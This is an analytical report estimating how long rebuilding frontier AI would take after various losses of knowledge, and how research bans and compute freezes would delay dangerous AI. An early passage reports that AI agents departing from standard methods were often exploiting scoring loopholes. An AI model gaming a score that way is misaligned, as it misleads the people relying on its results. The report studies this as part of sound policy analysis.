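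In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested the scientific side of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and an author may judge someone else's answer to his own question harshly. Still, the result fits a broader pattern in which agents carry out experiments much better than they decide which experiments to run.

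Agents also tend to stay close to known methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts. In 44% of them, the agent had added several established techniques to a standard approach, and only three solutions counted as novel. An agent that departed from standard techniques was more likely to be exploiting a loophole in the scoring than to have found something new. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) broke methods into modules and compared agents' designs with published ones. About 45% matched a human design in every module, and another 28% differed in just one. Agents also returned to the same few designs, typically trying only three or four distinct ones in a run that allowed up to ten solutions.

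This record is disappointing for a company at the frontier, but it is close to what a group in Case C needs, because the group's work consists largely of assembling established techniques into a working system. The lack of novelty would matter later, once the group had recovered the old methods and wanted to go beyond them. Rebuilders would need to watch for the loopholes, since a newcomer might easily mistake an inflated score for a real improvement.

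Restoring the field may also not require recovering the same methods. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could solve research problems with no literature to consult. One model rewrote the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, as problems with the solutions left out. A second model proposed a method for each problem and revised it in response to criticism. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the proposals, an automated judge accepted more than 70% as feasible and complete, but at most 19% matched the published method.

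For rebuilders, a different method that works is as good as the original. When 20 AI researchers compared a model's proposals with published solutions, without knowing which was which, they preferred the model's proposals 73.5% of the time. However, the researchers often disagreed with one another, and they were judging only descriptions, since nobody had implemented the proposals. Small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed that most plausible improvements save little compute. A model could therefore suggest a hundred sensible methods of which only a few were worth using, and the group would need chips and judgement to find them.

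Lee doubts that models can acquire that judgement on the job. Scientists who run experiments build up hunches long before they can explain them. A model's parameters are fixed after training, so an agent on a long project has to rely on written notes, and it loses any hunch it can't put into words when it starts afresh. Lee compares this to filling a post with a new temporary worker each week. He concedes that an agent can read its notes in seconds and go through hundreds of cycles while a person does one, which may make up for some of the loss.

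The objection is stronger against a fully automated laboratory than against the rebuilders in Case C, who are people and would develop their own hunches while the models supplied textbook knowledge. Once they had working training code, they could also train a surviving model further on their own results. The main danger is in the first months, when they would have too little experience to correct the model and could not yet train it on its mistakes.

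### Could a model reinvent what it had never read?

The surviving models discussed so far were trained on text that included the literature. Suppose instead that someone had removed it, perhaps because a government allowed only models with no knowledge of machine learning. If a model could work out the field again from general science, removing the literature would be pointless.

Telling a modern model to forget isn't a fair test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that models asked to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date still draw on later knowledge, especially when its link to the question is indirect. It is better to train a new model only on old text or to suppress one topic in an existing model, and researchers have tried both.

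Talkie is one of the largest models trained on old text. Its training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, around a fiftieth of the compute used to train the largest Olmo 3 model. Levine and colleagues showed talkie and related models a few example Python programs, then asked them to write new ones. The models' training text was not meant to mention digital computers. Given a hundred attempts at each problem, they solved a few, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

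This shows some grasp of how one operation undoes another, but it is very far from inventing a field. The models were also small and trained on poor-quality text. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Levine and colleagues found slow but steady improvement with scale, so a larger model might do considerably better.

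Later knowledge also leaks into the training text. Talkie's was supposed to end in 1930, but the model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks another model for this problem using descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It measures how poorly the model predicts each description, and tests it with questions it should be unable to answer if the event came after its cutoff. Any test of whether a model can invent something would need a similar check, because one stray document could describe the invention.

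Levine and colleagues propose such tests, including whether a model could come up with the helicopter, xerography or the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they don't report any results.

Zhao and colleagues took the second approach and have results. They trained three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop revealing the 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. A judging model gave a reward of 1 to an answer that was readable and disclosed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 to any other answer. They then gave the altered model a programming problem that only an efficient method could solve within the time limit. It could run code, submit solutions and use its own criticism of failed attempts. Each model had 128 tries per algorithm.

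Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never rediscovered by any model. The models did well on simple ideas, such as Huffman's method of giving short codes to common symbols, but always failed on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. A step-by-step description in plain words raised the best model's average success rate from 35% to 73%, and with that help two of the three models solved each of the 20 problems at least once. This suggests that a few surviving pages of notes could greatly help people trying to rebuild the field.

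Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what models could invent, because some of the suppressed knowledge probably remained. One of the models with the highest recovery rates still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in more than a quarter of the probes. But the training also damaged the models, which could lower the rates. After the 12-billion-parameter model lost the Hungarian algorithm, a method for matching workers to jobs, its score on an unrelated mathematics competition fell from 82% to 53%. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model was weaker, not because the idea was hard to find. The models were also far smaller than the best surviving ones would be.

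*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter version. Researchers would remove a result from a model, along with everything that could lead the model back to it, then supply only basic principles and have a program check any new derivation. The paper reports no experiment.

Inventing modern AI might be easier for a model than these failures suggest. Attention had been used for translation since 2014, and the main step the transformer's designers took in 2017 was to build the whole network around it and drop the part that read one token at a time. The Chinchilla correction came from training hundreds of models of different sizes and comparing them. Agents are already best at recombining known parts and running many experiments. Mishra and colleagues found that models failed most clearly when a solution had to come from a distant field, and neither the transformer nor the Chinchilla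 correction did.

That argument assumes that the model still has the ideas of 2016 to recombine. If all of machine learning were removed, the model would first have to invent neural networks and gradient descent, and there is little experimental evidence on whether it could.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of even the easier version, although it looks feasible. Researchers could train a model on web pages collected before the transformer paper appeared, give it chips and a programming language, and see whether it arrived at the design. Leakage would be easier to control than in talkie's case, because public web archives record when they collected each page. The main difficulty would probably be getting a model trained on that text alone, without help from newer models, to program well enough to run its own experiments.

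## How long would rebuilding take?

Nobody has tested whether a model could reinvent the transformer, but people have often reinvented one another's ideas. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

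Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, named two conditions for several people to make the same discovery independently. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Rebuilders would easily meet the second condition, since thousands of people would be looking for something they knew existed. They would also have the tools, because the chips survive in all four cases. The necessary knowledge is largely intact in Cases A and B, would have to be recovered from the models in Case C, and is mostly gone in Case D.

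Merton had made a stronger claim in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, quotes him as arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Brooke, a historian of science, explains Merton's reasoning in the London Review of Books: scientists worry so much about priority because they expect a rival to make the same discovery soon, so a discovery with a single author is usually one somebody else was about to make. This is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because no single discovery could count against it.

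Even if someone is bound to make a discovery again, it may take decades. Henry Cavendish kept many of his findings to himself, and other scientists later made them independently, which Merton took as support for his view that discoveries are bound to be made again. But Cavendish had worked out how electric current depends on voltage by 1781, and Georg Ohm didn't publish the law until 1827. Gregor Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865, and biologists mostly ignored it until 1900, when three of them reported the same results within months of each other.

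Backpropagation, the calculation behind each step of gradient descent, has a similar history. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos suggested that use in his 1974 thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it around 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Several people found the method with little or no help from one another, but it became widely known only sixteen years after Linnainmaa described it.

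A more recent case went much faster. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. Both companies had trained a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers, without two more elaborate techniques that many outsiders had expected to matter: searching through a tree of possible steps, and training a second model to score each step. Both had a hint, because OpenAI had announced four months earlier that it had used reinforcement learning to produce o1. Researchers may also have gossiped. Still, the case suggests that a one-sentence hint can be enough to lead separate teams to nearly the same method.

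### Ideas that had to wait

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmarks in the development of modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned on human preferences in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The longest gap was the 43 years before modern deep learning. If rebuilders faced a similar gap, rebuilding in Case D would take decades.

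Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) offers an explanation for such gaps. Hooker argues that an idea can win out over a better one because it suits the chips and software of its day. In one of her examples, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team managed the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. The lack of such hardware had held neural networks back for much of the previous decades.

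This suggests that good ideas can be slow to surface when the equipment doesn't suit them. But the rebuilders would inherit modern AI chips, which are designed around multiplying large matrices at low precision, and that is most of what a transformer does. Nvidia calls one part of its H100 chip the Transformer Engine. If the chip manuals count as general technology and survive, a reader in Case D would find in them the name of the main lost idea and a good description of the arithmetic it needs.

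Ample computing power would also have prevented one of the field's more expensive mistakes. Nobody corrected OpenAI's 2020 advice on how to balance parameters against training text until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that this was partly because exposing the error took a series of expensive training runs. A group with the chips of 2026 could afford that series in its first year.

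### What it helps to know

Epoch AI compares a breakthrough to the first four-minute mile. Once one company has done something, its rivals realise they can do it too and put serious effort into it.

Part of the benefit is persistence. Suppose a team gives an idea an even chance of being sound. Suppose also that an attempt at a sound idea still fails four times in five, because of a bug, a bad setting or too small a model. After n failures, the team should believe in the idea with probability

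P(sound | n failures) = 0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

The chance that the idea is sound falls to 25% after five failures and 10% after ten. Many teams would sensibly move on, but a team that always quit after five failures would abandon a third of its sound ideas. Rebuilders who know that the idea is sound would keep looking for the bug.

Misleading failures do happen in machine learning. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One warned that training on human preferences might not improve a model as small as GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A newcomer who tested the method on a small model first, which is the right approach for most ideas, would probably drop it.

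Knowing roughly how something works can save even more time. If only one of 20 approaches works and a team tries them in random order, it needs 10.5 attempts on average. A hint that rules out 16 of them cuts the average to 2.5. In Case A, the surviving papers and open models would rule out most of the wrong approaches. In Case D, hints would be limited to what the survivors remember.

### What the search costs

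AI companies' accounts give some idea of how much searching lies behind a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development computing that went on the final runs for released models. For MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which also goes by Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market filings and worked out the cost of each final run from its estimated FLOP. Their OpenAI figure is an earlier estimate. The last column follows from the shares:

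| Company | Period | Total computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If copying explains the whole difference from OpenAI, it saved Zhipu AI about a quarter of the search and MiniMax nearly two-thirds.

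That is a big assumption, and Denain and Wu consider their evidence on copying inconclusive. Anthropic claims that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which would have reduced its need to experiment. But without the final runs of its video generator, Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the others. Some of the spending also went on looking for new ideas, which a group trying only to regain an old level could skip.

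Spending on chips is roughly proportional to the time they run, so the same ratios give a rough estimate of how long the work would take. If the final run takes three months on all of a group's chips, the other work would take 28 months on those chips at OpenAI's ratio, or 10 months at MiniMax's.

Money would be a smaller problem. A final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at the price the Allen Institute paid, and searching at OpenAI's ratio would add about $13 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

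That commitment is roughly three times OpenAI's computing budget for 2025, and such fast growth has a surprising consequence for Case D. If the field's budget had tripled every year, all its earlier spending would add up to only half of this year's:

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

A group with this year's chips could then repeat every earlier experiment in about six months of chip time, or less, since older chips did less work per dollar. No group could go that fast, because people have to understand one result before they can plan the next experiment. In Case D, the chips would probably sit idle much of the time while people worked out what to try next.

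Hiring more people would speed up rebuilding, but less than proportionally. Forethought asked the five researchers it interviewed to imagine that AI copies of the staff supplied 900 times as much thinking, while computing power grew at its usual rate. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. If the speed-up follows a simple power law, ten times as much labour makes research only 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were. They were also thinking about the frontier, where experiments are most expensive, so extra people would probably be more useful to a group repeating older work with cheaper experiments.

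### A rough estimate for each case

The figures in this part are this report's rough estimates. They assume a government-backed group with 2,000 able recruits and as many chips as a leading AI company. The target is the level GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used as a stand-in for its training compute. Models of that level survive in Cases B and C, so the figures for those cases are estimates of how long the group would need before it could train a new one.

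Each entry gives a low, middle and high value in months:

| Stage | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training staff | 1 / 2 / 4 | 6 / 12 / 20 | 9 / 14 / 24 | 12 / 18 / 30 |
| 2. Rediscovering methods | 1 / 3 / 8 | 1 / 2 / 6 | 4 / 9 / 24 | 15 / 36 / 96 |
| 3. Software | 1 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 9 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 9 / 18 / 36 |
| 4. Data | 1 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 3 / 8 / 18 | 6 / 15 / 30 |
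| 5. Larger experiments | 1 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 5 / 12 | 6 / 10 / 20 | 9 / 18 / 36 |
| 6. Final run and later training | 3 / 4 / 6 | 3 / 5 / 9 | 3 / 6 / 10 | 4 / 7 / 12 |
| **Total** | **5 / 10 / 20** | **11 / 22 / 41** | **18 / 30 / 54** | **28 / 61 / 144** |

The first four stages can overlap. Some recruits can write software or clean text while others look for methods, and most of them will learn by doing this work. The larger experiments need the results of all four, and the final run needs the results of the experiments. So the total is

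total = longest of stages 1 to 4 + stage 5 + stage 6

The low total assumes that every stage goes well, and the high total assumes that every stage goes badly. They are therefore extremes rather than the ends of a statistical interval. The values rest on these assumptions:

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | recruits learn nearly everything they need on small models | they also need months of practice on large clusters | running large clusters is a craft that they learn through repeated failure |
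| Rediscovering methods | the main methods of every stage survive in some form | the main ideas survive but many details don't | the surviving information is vague or often wrong |
| Software | little needs rewriting, or the first rewrite works well | the group needs several rewrites to use its chips efficiently | each increase in scale exposes new faults |
| Data | simple filtering is good enough | the group has to test many mixtures and build new practice tasks | it also needs large amounts of work from human experts |
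| Larger experiments | results from small models carry over | some don't, and the group repeats the work | many don't, and the causes are hard to find |
| Final run and later training | the first attempt succeeds | faults cost a month or more | the group has to start again |

The low value for the final run comes from Epoch AI, which uses three months as a typical length. Whether the group's chips could finish in that time depends on its software:

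chip-hours = training compute / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision that Denain and Wu assume for most models. At 30% utilisation, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 470 million chip-hours, or three months on 217,000 chips. At 15%, it takes six months on the same chips. Byrnes guesses that a slapdash early program might run 20 times slower than a well-tuned one. At that speed the run would take five years, so the group could not skip the software stage and just wait longer for the run to finish.

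In Case A, the open-weight teams already have trained staff and working code, so they would mainly need the frontier companies' most recent methods and private data. The low total of five months assumes that one of these teams already had its next model well under way. The middle values allow six months of searching before the final run. That is less than even MiniMax's ratio implies under the earlier conversion, so it is reasonable only if MiniMax spent a good part of its budget on things other than catching up. If it didn't, the middle total should be four or five months longer.

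Training staff takes more than half of the 22 months in Case B, because the private files already contain the methods and data recipes. The 12 months allowed for this training is the most doubtful number. Bomb designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a recruit needed five years to become useful. If that were true of AI, the total would be 70 months, far above the high value in the table. That seems unlikely, since a beginner in AI can run thousands of cheap experiments, but nobody has trained a large staff this way without experienced colleagues.

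No single shortcut would help much in Case C, because several slow stages run side by side. Even if the surviving models could reproduce every lost method correctly on the first day, the middle total would still be 30 months, because the group would have to train its staff, write its software and find out what works on large clusters. Better AI tutors and programmers would help more, because they could shorten several stages at once. The table's estimates are based on tools about as good as the models of 2026, so rebuilding after a loss a few years later could be much faster.

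For Case D, the middle value assumes that the survivors remember the transformer, next-token prediction and gradient descent, but have to work out almost everything else. The low value assumes they also remember the outline of the later training stages. The high value assumes they know only that computers once held intelligent conversations. The middle total of about five years is a little over half the nine years between the transformer paper and Astra. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, notes that the original researchers went from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts along the way. The survivors would already have the data centres, but they would still have to train the experts, and Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.

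The total time in Case D depends mostly on how much people remember. With everything else at its middle value, the total ranges from 43 to 121 months depending on how long it takes to rediscover methods. The larger experiments are the next most important stage, and varying their length gives a total of 52 to 79 months. They matter most in Case C, where the total ranges from 26 to 40 months. Staff training matters most in Case B, where the total ranges from 16 to 30 months. In Case A, rediscovering methods and running larger experiments each change the total by five months.

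Good organisation would matter too. If the group ran all six stages one after another, the middle totals would rise to 17 months in Case A, 30 in Case B, 59 in Case C and 112 in Case D.

There is little to check these totals against. Rethink Priorities' six-month estimate for an independent discovery of GPT-3 or its scaling laws is broadly consistent with the middle value for Case A, where the target is harder but most of the field also survives. The estimate is of almost no use for checking the other cases.

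### Could thirty person-years be enough?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a new kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. Thirty researchers could do that much work in a year. By the middle estimate, the 2,000 recruits in Case D would put in about 10,000 person-years.

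The two numbers measure different things. Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, and he is predicting the progress of a future method that works more like the human brain. His 30 person-years begin only when that method is already doing impressive work that language models can't. He says that getting to that point would take a lot of work, and that the method itself is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

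Byrnes's main argument is that the algorithm behind the brain must be reasonably simple, because a fairly small genome specifies the brain, and people have used that same design to invent farming, science and rockets. Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes expects that a system able to reach human level this way would need little further research to surpass it. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train one.

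Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a simple core can still take a long time to find. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, yet the field needed years of research to learn it. He also expects weaker and less efficient versions of any new method to come first. He argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. Board games don't clearly support Byrnes's argument either, since Go and chess programs took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of the best.

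A second commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain may combine something like 20 separate innovations, any of which could be hard to find. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of them wouldn't yet outdo language models, so his count wouldn't have started. That reply is consistent, but it keeps his number small by placing most of the difficulty before the count starts.

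If Greenblatt is right about the 30-page guide, the field spent most of those years working out what to put in it, and a group that still had the guide could skip much of that search. It would then have to do the work that such a guide leaves out, which Byrnes's later essay describes in some detail. Apart from the transformer and the correction to the balance of parameters and text, Byrnes estimates, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He attributes much of the remaining progress to longer inputs, better data, software tuned to particular chips, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning.

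As a check, Byrnes looked at Karpathy's nanochat, which by early 2026 could match GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data)

He made up the split to see whether his explanation could fit the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. But if the split is even roughly right, better data saved more than better algorithms did, and a rebuilder with the 30 pages would still have a lot of work to do.

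Byrnes's brain-like method could in principle avoid these obstacles in Case D, because the neuroscience literature would survive as general science and the method would need few chips. But researchers have already searched for it for decades using that literature, and a group that had just lost every machine-learning specialist would be poorly placed to find it first.

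## If the field can be rebuilt, does slowing research still buy time?

If the middle estimates are right, a well-funded group would need ten months to regain today's frontier after losing only the leading companies, and about five years after losing every specialist, paper and trained model. Someone who thinks it is futile to suppress AI research could build an argument on those numbers:

1. A well-funded group can regain existing capability within some rebuild time.
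2. Suppressing research works by making knowledge scarce.
3. Therefore suppressing research delays AI by the rebuild time at most.

There is fairly good evidence for the first step in Case A but little in Case D. The estimates also assume government support, and people hiding from a government would take longer.

The second step overlooks most of what a law can do. A government can slow research by cutting off salaries, chips and grants, even if every paper stays available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban, rely mainly on this kind of deterrence. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some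 might share results secretly.

They give no evidence for that figure, and losing 99.9% of researchers wouldn't make research a thousand times slower. If the power law implied by Forethought's interviews also holds in reverse, a thousandfold cut in labour would slow research by a factor of 2 to 22. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because this calculation assumes the remaining 0.1% keep all the chips and work together openly.

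The biggest problem is drawing conclusions about slowing research from rebuild time, which measures how long people need to recover lost knowledge. Most proposals to slow AI are aimed at discoveries that haven't been made yet.

### Ideas that nobody has had

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the flow of research, but their plan doesn't require anyone to forget the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They fear that another paper like it might make powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware. Controls on chips would then have to be much more onerous, and would fail sooner.

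Researchers developing a new idea lack much of what makes rebuilding fast. They can't be sure the idea works, and they have no surviving model to distil from or old code to rerun. In Merton's terms, a ban leaves the accumulated knowledge in place but removes the many investigators who would otherwise work on the problem.

The line between old and new ideas is less clear than this suggests. Some ideas count as new to the world even though a company has already tested them and kept the results private. Researchers already have hints about others, such as the human brain for the method Byrnes expects. If an idea is close to being discovered, a few determined people may find it even under a ban. Historical cases of independent discovery vary too much to show how long that would take.

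### A simple model of delay

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when a developer trains a model with 100 times the effective compute of today's best. Nobody knows the right number, but 100 is convenient. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year. The wait is then

years = ln(100) / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.7

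Halting one kind of progress removes its term from the bottom of the fraction:

| Policy | Years until the dangerous level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing halted | 1.7 | – |
| Research halted | 2.9 | 1.2 years |
| Growth in training compute halted | 4.2 | 2.5 years |
| Both halted | never | unlimited |

Even a perfect research ban delays AI progress by little more than a year if developers can keep buying chips. Freezing compute delays it longer, but research gradually makes the freeze less effective. Combining the two policies delays progress by far more than the sum of their separate delays, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe algorithms and hardware as "two horses drawing the same cart off a cliff", want both.

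The "never" in the last row depends on perfect enforcement. If compute and algorithms each kept advancing at a tenth of their usual pace, AI would reach the dangerous level in 17 years, ten times the original wait.

The comparison between the two partial policies depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Nothing halted | Research halted | Compute growth halted |
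|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

If algorithms improve by more than a factor of 5 a year, the assumed growth rate of compute, halting research buys more time than halting compute growth. Published estimates fall both above and below that rate. So the faster someone thinks algorithms are improving, the more reason they have to want a research ban and to doubt that limits on chips will stay effective for long.

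An early halt also gains more time than a late one. Halting research at the 3× rate always makes the remaining wait about 70% longer, which adds years if the danger is distant but only months if it is close. If the dangerous level needs 10,000 times today's effective compute instead of 100, every number in both tables doubles.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar calculation in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. Using Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, he finds that if the leading developer pauses, a rogue developer with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects catching up to take longer in a real pause, because fewer people would be working on algorithms and they would have less compute for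 experiments.

### Adding a loss of knowledge

Now suppose the existing methods are also lost, and rebuilding them takes R years. For simplicity, assume that nobody makes new discoveries until the old methods are rebuilt.

If compute is frozen, the whole rebuild time is added to the wait:

years = R + 4.2

If compute keeps growing, the rebuilders finish with much bigger clusters than they started with, and this makes up for part of the lost time. As long as R is below 2.9,

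years = R + (ln 100 − R ln 5) / ln 15 = 1.7 + 0.41R

Each year of rebuilding then delays the dangerous level by only about five months. If a law also stops new research but can't stop people from recovering the old methods, the wait is either R or 2.9 years, whichever is longer. The table uses the middle rebuild times for Case C (2.5 years) and Case D (5.1 years):

| Policy | Knowledge intact | Case C loss | Case D loss |
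|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing halted | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | up to 5.1 years |
| New research halted | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | up to 5.1 years |
| Compute growth halted | 4.2 years | 6.7 years | 9.3 years |
| Both halted | never | never | never |

Two entries say "up to" because after several years of chip growth, half-recovered methods might be good enough to cross the line.

The sceptic is right that losing existing knowledge adds at most the time needed to rebuild it, and may add no delay. If new research stops but the number of chips keeps growing, a Case C loss makes no difference, because the rebuilders finish before there are enough chips. But the rebuild time does not limit how much delay halting new research can cause. Anyone who wants delay should therefore care much more about new experiments and new chips than about old papers, and destroying the literature would be a poor use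 of whatever political power a ban required.

### Where the model goes wrong

Assuming a steady threefold gain in efficiency each year leaves out the event that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, a single breakthrough. Suppose the chance that someone finds a method 100 times as efficient is 10% each year. A compute freeze that would otherwise last 4.2 years would then have about a 36% chance of failing early. If a research ban cut the yearly chance to 1%, that risk would drop to about 4%. These odds are invented, but they show that a research ban can be worthwhile even when its effect on average progress looks small. Its main benefit may be preventing a sudden failure of the limits on chips.

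The model also treats research and compute as independent, although researchers need chips for their experiments. In 2026 a forecaster tested this with the AI Futures Model, a detailed simulation of AI progress. With one colleague's settings, an AI able to take over the coding at an AI company arrives in 2030 by default, but in 2039 if compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027. The wait from then is four times as long, compared with 2.5 times in the simple model above.

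Stopping the growth two years later had a much smaller effect in the same simulation. With a freeze at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, after 2.2 years instead of the 1.2 it would have taken without the freeze. These dates deserve little trust, because the forecast's settings are partly guesses based on interviews and surveys. But it makes sense that a freeze would take time to slow research, since researchers would keep the chips they already had and only gradually feel the lack of those they would have bought.

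Spending on chips also depends on research, because companies buy chips expecting better models. Some of that spending would stop if research did, so a research ban would cause a delay of more than 1.2 years. A compute freeze, however, would give companies a stronger reason to look for more efficient ways to use the chips they have, which would shorten the delay from the freeze.

AI systems that do research could undo much of this delay. If they doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, raising the yearly factor from 3 to 9, a compute freeze would hold for 2.1 years instead of 4.2. A ban that removed human researchers but left capable models running on large clusters might not slow research much. The date of a halt also matters because the models available in 2026 still need people to choose the experiments, while later ones may not.

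### Does progress jump when a halt ends?

A common objection to pausing is that unused potential, called an overhang, builds up in the meantime. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for three years, while factories keep making chips and the largest cluster keeps growing fivefold a year. On the day the cap ends, a developer could start a run 125 times as large as any before it. That increase alone would be enough to cross the dangerous level in the model.

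The cap would still have delayed the danger, from 1.7 years to a little over three. But the world would lose the intermediate models that companies would otherwise have released, each giving some warning about the next. So an overhang can make a pause worse for safety even though the pause gains time. The overhang also depends on chips continuing to accumulate. If the same law had stopped clusters from growing, there would be no larger clusters to jump to.

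A halt to research alone could leave a different kind of backlog. Suppose a ban lasts two years, and afterwards researchers work at twice the old pace because they have bigger clusters and two years of untested hunches. They would catch up with the original path two years after the ban ended. If the danger was more than four years away when the ban began, the ban would not delay it. This is close to the worst case, because many researchers would have found other careers in the meantime, so progress might easily resume more slowly than before.

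A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found few. The clearest was in land speed records, where progress jumped after an interruption, but the faster pace didn't last. Few people had ever put much effort into setting those records.

A commenter proposed a bigger example, the Washington naval treaty, which largely stopped the building of new battleships until it lapsed in 1936. The Second World War followed, and by the commenter's count, which gave small escort carriers less weight, the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold by 1945. The post's author consulted a naval-history blogger and was not convinced, because the available tonnage figures were unreliable and a navy's size mostly reflects how threatened the country feels. Another commenter similarly argued that the United States would have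 built a great many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty.

That seems right, but part of the commenter's argument still holds. While the navies held back on building ships, engineers kept improving aircraft, so the carriers of the 1940s were far more useful than any the same shipyards could have launched in the 1920s. AI similarly depends on the chip industry, which would keep improving chips for games, scientific computing and running existing models even if nobody could legally train a larger model. Neural networks were limited for years by the available hardware, then improved very quickly with graphics chips that other industries had paid for. The lack of overhangs in other fields is therefore only mildly reassuring.

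The commenter also conceded that a world that had paused would always be behind one that hadn't. Few people in the debate seem to claim that an overhang cancels the whole delay. The practical question is how to end a halt without setting off a race. Carlsmith prefers lasting limits, loosened one stage at a time as developers show that the next stage is safe, over a single pause followed by a return to racing.

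### How long could a halt last?

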